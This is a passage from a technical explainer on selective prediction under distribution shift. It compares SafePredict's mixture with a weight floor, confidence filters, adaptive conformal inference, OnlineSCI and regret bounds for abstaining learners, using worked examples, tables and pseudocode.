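For 200 expected releases, k = 10 raises the allowed excess error rate from 0.11 to 0.44, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. A starting weight of 0.99998 without a floor would give an equally weak guarantee. The increase is tolerable on longer streams; with 20,000 expected releases, the allowed excess is at most 0.044.

Large values of k also push the first learning rate above 1.89, the limit of the proof's range for ε = 0.05. For k = 10, even the lower first rate in the paper's pseudocode, 2.4, exceeds this limit. The problem disappears after one or two resets, and a cap on η prevents it.

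### When the length of the stream is unknown

Setting α = k/T requires knowing T, but many systems run indefinitely. The update allows a different α in each round, so the floor can fall as the stream goes on. Adamskiy and colleagues analyse several such schedules for fixed share.

The simplest choice is a transfer of 1/(t + 1) after round t. The always-refusing sequence then starts with weight w_D,1/T, since the factors 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on cancel. The bound contains log T instead of k, which is 10.8 for 50,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. These values are close to k = 10, and the transfer can be used without knowing T in advance. But it is not strictly valid, because the expected number of releases of a predictor that never improves grows like log T, without limit, and those releases are as error-prone as the predictor itself.

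Making the transfers shrink faster fixes this. With a transfer of 1/(t + 1)² after round t, the always-refusing sequence always keeps at least half of its starting weight, so the penalty from these transfers never exceeds log 2, or 0.69. Late recoveries become slower because the floor is extremely low by then. Around round 50,000, a predictor with 2.5 percent errors needs about 1,400 rounds to recover at η = 0.5, compared with about 510 for the 1/(t + 1) schedule. That still seems a good tradeoff for a system with no planned end.

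### What the simulations found

Kocak and colleagues tested the floor on 12 simulated streams of 50,000 rounds each, including those described earlier. The predictor's error rate was constant in four streams and alternated between a low and a high value in the other eight, changing 5 or 10 times at equal intervals. They ran each stream with no floor and with k = 1, 5 and 10, using the doubling trick for η. They compared the results with an oracle that knew the current error rate, releasing every prediction when the rate was at or below the target and none when it was above.

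The table gives selected results from the supplement by Kocak and colleagues. Each cell shows the expected share of predictions released, with the released error rate as a multiple of the target in brackets.

| Predictor's error rate | Oracle | No floor | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 100% | 98.5% (0.50) | 98.7% (0.50) | 99.3% (0.50) | 99.7% (0.50) |
| 4.5% | 100% | 59.2% (0.91) | 75.1% (0.91) | 98.6% (0.87) | 97.5% (0.91) |
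| 10% | 0% | 0.7% (1.65) | 1.1% (1.69) | 1.6% (1.65) | 2.7% (1.48) |
| 2.5% and 10%, 5 changes | 50% | 19.9% (0.92) | 57.9% (0.99) | 66.0% (0.93) | 60.2% (0.79) |
| 2.5% and 25%, 5 changes | 50% | 15.5% (0.94) | 46.3% (1.00) | 50.9% (0.84) | 50.6% (0.65) |
| 2.5% and 10%, 10 changes | 54.5% | 8.3% (0.65) | 41.9% (0.95) | 61.3% (0.95) | 65.7% (0.88) |
| 4.5% and 10%, 10 changes | 54.5% | 5.9% (0.98) | 11.8% (1.05) | 27.0% (1.05) | 37.3% (1.02) |

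The floor makes the largest difference in the streams with changes. Without it, the system released predictions during the first good period and the beginning of the next bad one, and almost none after that. (The paper's formula puts a bad period first, but the oracle's 54.5 percent, or 6/11, requires the 11-period streams to start with a good one.) In the stream that alternates between 2.5 and 25 percent, each good period puts the predictor about 210 errors ahead of the target and each bad period puts it about 1,670 behind, so without the floor w_P could never recover after the first bad period. Even k = 1, which adds one unit to the logarithm in the bound, tripled the share released.

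Recovery was much less complete in the last stream, where the good periods were only half a percentage point below the target. With k = 10, the system released 37.3 percent, compared with the oracle's 54.5 percent. The weight climbs slowly when the margin is narrow, and each good period lasted only about 4,500 rounds.

The results for constant error rates need more caution. At 4.5 percent, the share released rose from 59.2 percent with no floor to 98.6 percent with k = 5, but the floor itself probably contributed little to the increase. The formula for the learning rate includes k, so η started 2.9 times higher with k = 5 than with no floor, and 3.9 times higher with k = 10. The earlier random-walk calculation for this error rate, with η fixed at 0.5 and no floor, gave nearly 1,000 refusals, or a release share of about 98 percent. The higher learning rate alone could therefore account for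 the whole improvement. The same applies at 2.5 percent, where w_P never stays near the floor for long. The simulations did not include a test that varied the floor while holding η fixed, which would separate the two effects.

### More releases are not always better

Kocak and colleagues conclude that efficiency increases with α. It generally does, but in three of the 12 streams the share released fell between k = 5 and k = 10. The largest drop was from 66.0 to 60.2 percent, in the stream that alternates between 2.5 and 10 percent with 5 changes. Each setting had only one random stream, so small differences, such as the one between 98.6 and 97.5 percent, may be due to chance.

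The larger drop is less bad than it looks, because the higher floor (k = 10) released slightly more of the good predictions and considerably fewer of the bad ones. Rough estimates from the released error rate show that releases in good periods rose from about 47 percent of all rounds with k = 5 to 49 percent with k = 10, while releases in bad periods fell from about 19 to 12 percent.

This calculation also explains how the mixture can release more than the oracle. The oracle refuses everything when the error rate is 10 percent, even though the good periods at 2.5 percent leave its average far below the target. SafePredict has to meet the target only on average, and after a good period w_P stays high until new errors offset the earlier low error rate. A rule that knew the error rates could release all the predictions from good periods and half of those from bad periods, 75 percent in total,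 and still have an average error rate of exactly 5 percent. The oracle is therefore a benchmark for tracking the changes, not an upper limit on efficiency. Releasing more than the oracle is not necessarily an advantage, because the extra predictions are wrong one time in ten and the good average before them doesn't help the people who receive them.

### Predictors that never meet the target

When the predictor had a constant error rate of 10 percent, twice the target, the error rate among released predictions was about 1.5 to 1.7 times the target at every floor. The system released few predictions, though the number rose with the floor, from about 350 to 1,350. When the predictor had 25 percent errors, the system released at most about 100 predictions, and their error rate was 2.9 to 4.9 times the target.

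None of this contradicts the guarantee, which is very loose for so few releases. With k = 10 and 1,350 expected releases, the bound for the doubling trick allows an excess error rate of up to 0.58, and the actual excess was about 0.024. But the released error rate is not close to 5 percent from the beginning.

Chance could again explain why the released error rate was below the predictor's own 10 percent. The weight w_P rises during stretches that happen to have few errors, and in a single stream a few such stretches can account for most of the releases and lower the released error rate.

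In the eight streams with changes, the released error rate never exceeded the target by more than 7 percent in relative terms, so it was at most about 5.34 percent. The system made many more releases in these streams, and the good periods kept the average error rate down.

### Picking values

Because recovery time depends only on the logarithm of α, a low floor gives most of the benefit. On a stream of a million rounds, k = 5 means α = 0.000005, and a predictor with 2.5 percent errors still recovers in about 630 rounds at η = 0.5. A k between 1 and 5 therefore seems reasonable in most cases, with the higher values for predictors whose good periods are short. Kocak and colleagues used k = 5 for the image and text datasets in the later version of their paper and k = 10 in the preprint. Where labels arrive only for released predictions, the floor also provides labels, which may justify a higher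 value.

If someone knows when the predictor was repaired, a manual restart adds less to the error bound than a floor does. Returning w_P to 0.5 after a repair adds another log(2)/η to the bound, or 1.4 excess errors at η = 0.5, while a floor with k = 5 adds 10 over the whole stream. A hospital that replaces a faulty scanner can restart the mixture that day. The floor is for changes that nobody notices or can date, such as a gradual shift in the mix of patients.

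A program can also tune the rate of sharing from the data. Bousquet does this for fixed share in *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-Line Shifting Algorithms*, using memory proportional to the number of experts times the number of rounds. For one predictor and a default over 50,000 rounds, the program would store roughly 100,000 numbers, which current hardware can easily handle. However, the method assumes a logarithmic loss, so SafePredict's error bound would need a new proof.

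## Adding a confidence filter so that hard cases are refused

The mixture uses only past losses, so no setting of the learning rate, starting weight or floor lets it distinguish hard cases from easy ones. A confidence filter can, because it uses the current case. In his defence slides, Kocak says that the mixture infers when it is safe to predict and the filter picks out the easy predictions. A system with both can refuse hard cases in normal times and almost all cases when the filter stops working.

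### How the filter works

The filter passes a prediction only if the model's score is above the confidence threshold introduced earlier. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes choosing this threshold as the central problem. The threshold should keep the error rate on released predictions below the target while releasing as many predictions as possible.

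With known label probabilities the solution is simple. Chow showed in 1970 that the best rule refuses whenever the most likely label's probability falls below a fixed level. In practice the scores are only estimates, so the usual method takes some labelled cases held out of training and picks the lowest threshold at which the error rate among the passed cases is at most ε. One of Kocak's backup slides gives the guarantee. With l held-out cases and probability at least 1 − δ,

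released error rate ≤ ε + (1/share released) · √(log(l/δ)/(2l))

If the filter releases 80 percent of cases and the user wants 95 percent confidence, the limit on the excess is about 3 percentage points with 10,000 held-out cases. With 200, the limit is 18 points, which guarantees little. Both figures assume that new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones.

A stricter threshold doesn't always lower the error rate. If two of the ten most confident predictions are wrong, a threshold that passes only those ten has an error rate of 20 percent, which can be higher than the rate at a looser threshold. To handle this, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that the lowest-threshold rule is stable, meaning roughly that one extra case changes its result very little, and derives an accuracy guarantee from that. This result also applies to fixed data, not to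 a stream that changes.

### Putting the mixture behind the filter

Kocak and colleagues stack the two in a pipeline, with the base predictor first, then the filter, then the mixture:

```
for each round:
    get the prediction and its confidence score
    if the score is not above the threshold:
        refuse, and leave w_P unchanged
    otherwise:
        release with probability w_P, else refuse
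        observe the label and update w_P as usual
```

Leaving w_P unchanged when the filter refuses has the same effect as giving the refusal a loss of ε, since a loss equal to ε doesn't move the odds. Giving it a loss of 0 would be a serious mistake. Suppose the filter refuses 80 cases out of 100 and 4 of the other 20 predictions are wrong. The average loss over all 100 rounds would be only 4 percent, so with a 5 percent target w_P would rise, and the system would keep releasing predictions even though 20 percent of those that pass the filter are wrong.

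The error bound still holds for the pipeline because its proof assumes nothing about where the predictions come from. Only cases that pass the filter now count as rounds, so the weight floor adds a little less to the bound. The mixture doesn't need labels for the cases the filter refused, but retraining the predictor or resetting the threshold usually requires them.

### An invented example

Suppose a model is wrong on 8 percent of 10,000 cases and the target is 5 percent. A filter passes 8,000 of the cases, with an error rate of 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they fix the rest. The passed cases contain 240 errors, so the 2,000 refused cases contain the other 560, an error rate of 28 percent. With η = 0.5, a starting weight of 0.5 and no floor, the expected results are:

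| System | Predictions released | Error rate on them |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 10,000 | 8% |
| Mixture alone | about 70 | about 8% |
| Filter alone | 8,000 | 3% |
| Filter, then mixture | about 7,900 | 3% |

The mixture alone is useless here because the model's average is above the target. When placed after the filter, the mixture refuses only about 90 of the 8,000 cases that the filter passes, nearly all of them early on.

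As long as nothing changes, the filter alone does slightly better than the pipeline. But suppose the data shift and the error rate on passed cases jumps to 15 percent. The filter alone would keep releasing predictions at that error rate. In the pipeline, w_P falls, but not immediately, because the 8,000 good cases have built up a surplus of 160 errors. It takes about 1,600 more passed cases to use up the surplus and bring w_P back to 0.5, and roughly 240 of those predictions are wrong.

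A better score would allow fewer refusals. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) shows that any method that meets the target must refuse at least a share (p − ε)/(1 − ε) of cases, where p is the model's error rate. In the example that is 0.03/0.95, or 3.2 percent, and reaching it requires a score that ranks wrong predictions below right ones. The invented filter refuses 20 percent, and 1,440 of the 2,000 predictions it withholds are correct. It refuses more than the minimum partly because its scores are imperfect and partly because it has a stricter error rate of 3 percent.

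That strictness is useful because the mixture needs a margin below the target. The next table shows results for other error rates on passed cases, again with η = 0.5.

| Error rate on passed cases | Refusals added by the mixture | Surplus after 8,000 passed cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | nearly 1,000 | 40 errors |
| 3% | about 90 | 160 errors |
| 1% | about 36 | 320 errors |

A filter that barely meets the target causes many extra refusals. A very strict filter refuses more cases itself, lets the surplus grow, and delays the response to a later failure. A filter target somewhat below the mixture's seems a sensible compromise, perhaps 3 percent when the mixture's target is 5 percent.

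### Tests with shuffled labels

In the 2017 preprint, Kocak and colleagues first tested the pipeline on 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with a target of 8 percent. They used a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and retrained it every 100 cases. After case 5,000 they randomly permuted the labels, so that every 3 might now be labelled a 7, for example. The filter alone exceeded the target after the change, but the pipeline met it. The pipeline released nearly as many predictions as the filter alone before the change and considerably fewer afterwards.

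The filter in this version was also at a disadvantage because it set its threshold by cross-validation on all earlier cases. Even 500 cases after the change, only 9 percent of those earlier cases had the new labels.

In their supplement, Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues repeated the test on six datasets from the public UCI repository. The tasks included recognizing letters, identifying forest types and predicting the outcome of Connect-4 games. The target error rates ranged from 7 percent for detecting coding regions in RNA to 25 percent for forest types. They set each target by training a random forest on 2,500 spare cases and measuring its error rate on other spare cases, so the targets were close to the error rate the base predictor could reach partway through the run. They drew the same conclusions as for MNIST, but the supplement shows the results only as plots.

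The revised paper replaced the forest with neural networks and made the changes more frequent, with the labels changing every 2,000 cases. Kocak and colleagues ran 10,000 cases each from MNIST, IMDB (film reviews to classify as positive or negative) and the Reuters news dataset. They set a target error rate of 5 percent and a weight floor of 5/T, or 0.0005. Every 200 cases, they retrained the network on all the data so far and reset the filter's threshold to the lowest value that kept the error rate under 5 percent on the latest 200 cases. They measured that error rate with a network trained without those cases.

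After the changes, the filter alone again missed the target, while the pipeline stayed valid. A rough calculation for MNIST shows that a short delay in updating the threshold is enough to cause this. Suppose the filter releases 90 percent of the first 2,000 cases with 5 percent errors, which makes 90 errors in 1,800 releases. The labels then change, and the old threshold stays in force for another 200 cases. A random permutation leaves one of the ten digits unchanged on average, so about 160 of the next 180 releases are wrong. Even if the filter reacts perfectly from then on, the overall error rate has already risen to about 13 percent.

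Shuffling labels is an especially hard test for a confidence filter. The images and texts look the same as before, so the network stays just as confident while most of its answers become wrong. A real change, such as a new scanner, often makes the inputs look unfamiliar and lowers at least some of the confidence scores. The tests therefore show that the mixture can stop a filter that has failed completely, but they are weaker evidence about gradual drift.

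Reuters was the hardest dataset for the mixture alone, which released almost nothing (the 16.44 expected releases noted earlier). As in the invented example, the average is too poor for the mixture, but some cases may still be easy. The published results for the pipeline are again plots, from a single random ordering of each dataset, so they don't show how much the results would vary between runs.

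### Discarding old data when refusals pile up

After a label change, the pipeline stays safe but releases few predictions, because the network still learns from thousands of cases with the old labels. Kocak and colleagues therefore added an "amnesic" variant. If the mixture refuses many cases that the filter had passed, the old data probably no longer apply, so this variant discards them and restarts the network and the filter using only the latest cases. In both versions of the paper, this variant gave the best combination of error rate and releases. The error bound still holds because it covers any base predictor, including one that restarts.

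The two versions use very different triggers for the restart. In the 2017 preprint, it happens when the mixture has refused more than half of the last 100 passed predictions. A few unlucky errors can easily cause a false alarm, because w_P starts at 0.5 and returns there after every reset of the doubling trick. In the revised paper, the restart happens only when the average w_P over the predictions in the last 200 cases falls below 0.01.

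The stricter trigger can miss moderate failures. With evenly spread errors, the floor keeps w_P near α/(η(p − ε)), where p is the error rate on passed cases. For α = 0.0005 and η = 0.5, this weight falls below 0.01 only if p is above 15 percent. At p = 10 percent, w_P settles near 0.02, so the system refuses 98 percent of the passed cases and never restarts. The trigger should therefore depend on the floor and the learning rate.

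Restarting also leaves the network with little to learn from, since 200 cases contain only about 20 examples of each digit. And it sometimes discards data that later become useful again. IMDB has only two labels, which Kocak and colleagues swapped at each change, so the second swap restored the original labels. By then the amnesic variant may have thrown away 2,000 correctly labelled reviews.

SafePredict seems to have had little follow-up. There appears to be no independent replication of these experiments and no published account of the method in routine use. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) classifies thirteen earlier approaches to controlling a deployed model's errors and does not include SafePredict. Most recent work adjusts the filter's threshold instead.

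### Moving the threshold after each label

The best-known method of this kind is adaptive conformal inference, or ACI, from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It outputs a set of possible labels instead of a single prediction. Each label gets a score for how badly it fits the case, and the set contains every label whose score is at most a threshold q. After the true label arrives, the method computes

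new q = q + γ(miss − ε)

where miss is 1 if the set left out the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. A miss makes later sets larger, and a hit makes them slightly smaller. (This is the form used by Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Gibbs and Candès originally adjusted the nominal error level.)

The arithmetic is the same as for SafePredict's log odds, which change by η(ε − ℓ) per round. The difference is that ACI's running total affects the errors themselves. If q rises above the highest possible score, the set contains every label and can't miss, so q comes down again. If it falls below the lowest score, the set is empty and must miss, so q goes up. With scores between 0 and 1, q therefore stays within γ of that range. Its total change is γ times (misses − εT), which gives

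|misses − εT| ≤ (1 + γ)/γ

For γ = 0.005, the number of misses is within 201 of the target, so the miss rate is within about 2 percentage points of the target after 10,000 rounds. The bound holds for every sequence and applies to the actual misses in each run, whereas SafePredict's bound applies to an average over random draws.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the volatility of 12 stocks, with a target miss rate of 10 percent. With a fixed error level, the sets missed far too often in some periods, including for Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's two-year average miss rates stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. The main text shows four stocks on which the fixed method clearly failed, but ACI did well on all 12.

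Later work examines a drawback of this tight control. Over 10,000 rounds, even a perfect rule with a 5 percent error probability in every round will typically be about 22 errors away from the expected 500. A method that must stay closer has to compensate for luck, for instance by enlarging its sets after an unlucky run even though nothing has changed. Gui and colleagues prove that a long-run guarantee need not slow convergence on stable data if the permitted deviation shrinks no faster than 1/√T. A tighter guarantee makes the error probability fluctuate more, and ACI with a constant step enforces a deviation of order 1/T. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, slow adaptation, by recalculating all past prediction errors as new data arrive.

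### Why label sets are not refusals

A user could turn ACI into a refusal rule by releasing a prediction only when the set contains exactly one label. But the guarantee covers all rounds, and a large set that contains the true label counts as a success. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error rate on released predictions can be much too high. With two possible labels, a set containing both is never wrong. If 10 percent of all sets miss the true label and 60 percent contain exactly one label, the error rate among those single-label sets can be as high as 10/60, or 17 percent.

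Their own method, OnlineSCI, updates the threshold only on released cases. For a confidence threshold, a released error raises it by γ(1 − ε), a correct release lowers it by γε, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. As in SafePredict, one error offsets 19 correct releases at a 5 percent target. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold starts at 0.5, and γ stays at 0.01. Because the threshold can rise by at most about 0.51, released errors can exceed ε times the number of releases by at most 51, however long the stream. (Humbert and colleagues use steps that shrink with the number of releases, so that the error probability also settles down on stable data.)

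This rule needs labels only for released cases, but it can get stuck. If the threshold is at 0.9, eleven released errors in a row push it above 1. The system then releases nothing, so the threshold never updates again, even if the model recovers. Humbert and colleagues show that their convergence bound for this kind of rule has to allow some probability of failure. The weight floor keeps SafePredict from getting stuck in the same way, provided that labels keep arriving after refusals.

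Khosravi and Huo aim for a stronger guarantee that holds at every moment of the run. Their example is a hospital whose contract caps errors at 5 percent of released answers, so a good average later in the year can't make up for a bad start. Their method keeps an imaginary betting account for each of 15 candidate thresholds. The account grows when the threshold would have released a correct answer and shrinks when it would have released a wrong one. If the threshold's true error rate is above the cap, the bets lose money on average, so the account is unlikely ever to become large. The system uses the most permissive threshold whose account has grown enough, and refuses everything until there is one.

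The method starts slowly. For 95 percent confidence and 15 thresholds, an account has to grow almost 500-fold. With the paper's betting rule and a 5 percent cap, that takes at least 2,200 cases, even for a threshold that lets no errors through. The method also needs an automatic check of every answer, error rates that fall as the threshold gets stricter, and limited drift. Khosravi and Huo report that it was the only one of ten methods that stayed within the error limit and still released answers in every test.

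### Which method to use

| Method | What it limits | Labels it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed confidence filter | Errors on released cases, if the population stays the same | Held-out cases only | Fails without warning after a shift |
| Filter, then mixture | Average errors on released cases | All cases the filter passes | Closes entirely instead of becoming stricter |
| ACI | Misses over all rounds | All cases | No limit for single-label releases |
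| OnlineSCI | Errors on released cases | Released cases, for the threshold | Refusals can become permanent |
| Conformal Selective Acting | Errors on released cases, at every moment | All cases | Slow start, limited drift |

ACI is the natural choice when a short list of possible labels is useful, such as when a doctor will examine the candidates anyway. For releasing single predictions, the choice depends mostly on what is likely to go wrong. If the scores still rank cases well and only the right cut-off has moved, a moving threshold is better because it can become stricter and keep the easiest cases, whereas the mixture responds to a threshold that is too low by refusing easy and hard cases alike.

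The mixture is more useful when the confidence scores may become uninformative, as in the shuffled-label tests, and someone still labels the refused cases. If refused cases go unlabeled, a better fit is OnlineSCI or the threshold learner of Lee and colleagues, which works with partial feedback. A user can also combine the approaches by putting the mixture behind a filter with a moving threshold. The filter then handles ordinary drift, and the mixture is needed only when no threshold works.

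## Refusing when several predictors disagree

A confidence filter relies on one model's estimate of how hard a case is. A user with several predictors can also judge difficulty by whether they agree. In the main method for using this agreement, the user sets a penalty, c, for each refusal instead of a target error rate.

### Chow's rule and the price of a refusal

A correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a refusal has a loss of c. If an error costs a hospital €400 on average and a manual reading costs €40, then c = 0.1. Releasing an answer that has probability q of being wrong gives an expected loss of q, so refusing is better whenever q is greater than c. This is Chow's 1970 rule, which requires a fixed confidence level of 1 − c to release an answer. With two possible labels, the more likely one is wrong at most half the time, so the rule never refuses when c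 is above ½.

SafePredict assigns the refusing default a loss of ε, so each refusal adds ε to the mixture's loss. The weight update then makes Chow's comparison with c = ε, but uses the predictor's record instead of the chance of error on the current case. A user who sets a 5 percent target error rate therefore implicitly treats a refusal as one twentieth as bad as an error.

### Refusing in proportion to disagreement

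Neu and Zhivotovskiy study yes/no prediction with N experts that always answer. Only the learner can refuse, at a price c below ½.

```
choose η and give each of the N experts weight 1/N
for each round:
    collect the experts' yes/no answers
    p = total weight behind the leading answer
    refuse with probability 2·(1 − p)
    otherwise release the leading answer
    observe the label
    multiply the weight of each wrong expert by exp(−η)
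    rescale the weights to sum to 1
```

If the experts are unanimous, p is 1 and the learner never refuses. If the weight splits evenly, it always refuses.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose experts with 80 percent of the weight answer yes and the rest answer no. Ordinary exponential weights draws one expert at random according to weight, so it outputs yes with probability 0.8 and no with probability 0.2. The new rule converts the 0.2 probability of no, and 0.2 of the probability of yes, into refusals. It therefore outputs yes with probability 0.6 and refuses with probability 0.4.

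Exactly one of the two removed answers is always wrong, so together they contributed 0.2 to the expected loss. The refusals that replace them contribute 0.4c, or 0.16 at c = 0.4. The replacement therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.04 whichever label is correct, and in general by (1 − 2c)(1 − p).

The learner still has to randomize. Neu and Zhivotovskiy consider two experts, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. An opponent who can predict the learner's choices can make every released answer wrong and one expert right in every refused round, so the regret is at least cT/2. Refusing every round doesn't help, because the learner then loses c per round while that expert makes no mistakes.

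### Why the regret stops growing

In the standard bound for exponential weights, the term that grows with T comes from the gap between the expected loss of the draw and the mix loss. Here the reduction in loss from refusing can be at least as large as that gap in every round.

Let r be the weight of the experts that are wrong in a given round. Their losses are 0 or 1, so the variance of the loss under the weights is r(1 − r). As shown earlier, the gap is at most η times the variance as long as η is below about 1.79. The saving is (1 − 2c) times the smaller of r and 1 − r, and r(1 − r) is never larger than either of them. With η = 1 − 2c, the gap therefore never exceeds the saving, and the learner's expected loss is at most the mix loss. Since the mix losses add up to at most the best expert's loss plus log(N)/η,

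regret ≤ log(N)/(1 − 2c)

This bound doesn't depend on T, the number of rounds. For 10 experts, c = 0.4 and 10,000 rounds, it is about 11.5, while the standard bound without refusals is about 107. After a million rounds, this bound is still about 11.5, while the standard one has grown to about 1,073.

The introduction to Neu and Zhivotovskiy's paper states the same bound, but their main theorem allows η = 2(1 − 2c), which would halve the bound to 5.8 in the example. That version is wrong. Its proof uses the inequality (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 1 + η/2, which fails for every positive η. In a simple counterexample, the ten experts take turns being the only one that is right. Each expert then makes nine mistakes in every ten rounds, but the learner with η = 0.4 has an expected loss of 9.004. The excess accumulates, and the regret passes 5.8 before round 15,000. With η = 0.2, the learner's expected loss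 is 8.905 per ten rounds, lower than any expert's.

Some of the improvement remains. The proof requires (1 − e^(−η))/η ≥ 2c and (e^η − 1)/η ≤ 2(1 − c). At c = 0.4, both conditions hold for η up to about 0.354, which gives a bound of 6.5.

### What happens as c approaches ½

The saving per round is proportional to 1 − 2c, so it vanishes as c approaches ½. At c = ½, a refusal incurs the same expected loss as a coin flip, which the learner could always have used instead. As the saving shrinks, the learning rate has to shrink with it, and the bound grows.

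| Price c | η = 1 − 2c | Regret bound for 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 11.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 23 |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 115 |

At c = 0.49, the bound is no better than the standard bound of 107 for 10,000 rounds, but it would be far better for a million. Neu and Zhivotovskiy prove that for c between ¼ and ½, no algorithm can improve on the smaller of the two bounds by more than a constant factor.

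The price of refusing, c, may also vary between rounds, for instance because radiologists are busier at night. Each round whose price is too close to ½ for the chosen η adds at most η/8 to the regret. If c is normally 0.4 but rises to 0.5 in 100 of the rounds, the regret bound rises from 11.5 to 14.

The AdaHedge version by van der Hoeven uses the same refusal probability and can be run without knowing c. Its bound adds (4/3)log(N) + 2, for a total of 16.6 in the example. Its proof also uses the variance, so it avoids the faulty inequality.

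All these bounds hold on average over the learner's random draws. van der Hoeven, Zhivotovskiy and Cesa-Bianchi (2022), in *A Regret-Variance Trade-Off in Online Learning*, show that the AdaHedge version also has a bound for individual runs that doesn't grow with T. They choose a smaller η in the analysis, which leaves part of the saving to offset unlucky draws. With 95 percent probability, the regret in the example is at most about 67.

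SafePredict has no comparable bound, because its comparison strategies include a default that refuses. Neu and Zhivotovskiy point out that their learner can refuse, which their experts cannot do. SafePredict does not have this advantage over its comparison strategies.

### What the bound means for errors and refusals

The learner's loss is its number of mistakes plus c times its number of refusals. Suppose the best of the ten experts makes 300 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and c = 0.4. The learner's expected loss is then at most 311.5, so it refuses at most 779 cases on average. If it refuses 500, those refusals add 200 to the loss, so the expected number of mistakes among the 9,500 released answers is at most 111.5. The error rate on those answers is therefore at most about 1.2 percent, compared with 3 percent for the best expert.

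A weakness of the rule is that the refusal probability doesn't depend on c, the loss for refusing, which affects only the learning rate. When 90 percent of the weight is on one answer, the learner refuses with probability 0.2 whether c is 0.05 or 0.45. If the weights were true probabilities, Chow's rule would always refuse in this case if c were 0.05 and never if it were 0.45. The weights actually measure the experts' past performance, but a user who loses very little by refusing would probably want more refusals than this rule provides.

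The rule also can't detect errors that the experts share. If ten models learned from the same mislabelled data and always agree, the learner never refuses, even if they are wrong 30 percent of the time. Its regret is zero because its loss equals the best expert's. With a loss of c = 0.1 per refusal, refusing every time would have led to a third of that loss.

### Counting mistakes and refusals separately

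*Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, November 2026) studies prediction without a fixed penalty for refusing. An adversary inserts cases into a stream of clean ones, which come from one fixed population, and the learner can't tell which are which. All labels follow one unknown rule from a known class, so the adversary can choose difficult cases but can't falsify their labels. Mistakes count in every round, but refusals count only on clean cases.

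The motivating example is a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and starts work on it early. A wrong prediction wastes that work, while waiting gives up a possible speed-up. Losing the speed-up matters for ordinary programs but not for inputs designed to cause trouble.

The learner keeps track of the candidate rules consistent with its past mistakes and measures how much they leave undecided. A set of cases is "shattered" if the candidates can label it in every possible way, and the class's VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set it can shatter. When the clean population is known, the measure is

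potential = ρ_0 + β · ρ_1 + β² · ρ_2 + … + β^d · ρ_d

where ρ_k is the probability that the remaining candidates shatter k fresh clean cases, and the user chooses β. For each new case, the learner computes what the potential would be if the label were yes and if it were no. It refuses if both values exceed three quarters of the current potential, and otherwise predicts the label with the larger value.

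Each mistake leaves the potential at the smaller value, which cuts it by at least a quarter. The potential starts at no more than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, so there are at most d · log(1 + β)/log(4/3) mistakes. The expected number of clean refusals is at most 2T/β. Setting β = T gives at most two expected clean refusals and a mistake bound that grows like d · log(T).

Suppose the unknown rule answers yes when a test score exceeds some cut-off, so d = 1. After a few mistakes, the learner knows a range that contains the cut-off. If a share m of clean cases have scores in that range, the potential is 1 + βm, and the learner can refuse only when m is below 1/β. While the range is wide, the learner predicts, because each mistake at least halves m. Once the range is narrow, it starts refusing, because clean cases rarely land there. The adversary can insert any number of cases in the range,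 but the learner is not penalized for refusing them. With T = β = 10,000, the general bound allows 32 mistakes, but the learner makes at most 15 in this example.

This rule differs from refusing whenever a large minority disagrees. It may still make a prediction on a case that divides the candidates evenly, because a mistake would eliminate half of them, whereas Neu and Zhivotovskiy's learner would always refuse such a case.

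If the clean population is unknown, the learner must use past cases in place of the probabilities. For an adversary that fixes its insertions in advance, Blanchard and colleagues prove that a learner can keep the total of mistakes and expected clean refusals to order √(dT), and that no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The previous best result for general classes was of order T^(3/4) for each count. The user can also trade one kind of failure for the other, with about T^a mistakes and dT^(1 − a) clean refusals for any a from 0 to 1. These results are theoretical, since computing the potential typically takes time exponential in d.

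For adversaries that react to the learner, the paper adds a method that weights several experts, which can also refuse. The learner refuses only when every label has less than a fraction κ of the total weight behind it, so it refuses when refusal is widespread among the experts, not when they disagree. The method's guarantee is loose for problems of ordinary size. With ten experts, the best of which makes five mistakes in 10,000 rounds, setting κ = 0.02 guarantees only that the learner makes at most about 1,350 mistakes and refuses at most about 1,600 more times than that expert.

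### Choosing between a price and a target

A penalty for refusing is compared with each case's chance of error, while a target error rate applies to the average over released cases. Suppose 90 percent of a hospital's scans have a 1 percent chance of error and the rest have a 20 percent chance, and the hospital knows which are which. With a penalty of 0.05, Chow's rule refuses the difficult scans, and the released error rate is 1 percent. A 5 percent target would let the hospital release everything, because the overall error rate is only 2.9 percent. If every scan instead had an 8 percent chance of error, the hospital would release them all with a penalty of 0.1 but none with a 5 percent target.

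Setting a penalty for refusals makes sense when the hospital can estimate the losses from errors and refusals and wants to minimize their total. But the penalty does not limit the error rate of released predictions, as the ten models with shared errors show. If a contract or regulator sets a maximum error rate, the user needs a target error rate. SafePredict can limit the error rate through its implicit refusal penalty only because always refusing is one of the strategies it competes with.

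A user can combine the two methods by putting SafePredict behind the disagreement rule, as with a confidence filter. The experts' weighted answer becomes the base prediction. The disagreement rule removes cases where the experts disagree, while SafePredict stops releasing predictions if the experts start to make the same mistakes.

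## Learning when refused cases go unlabelled

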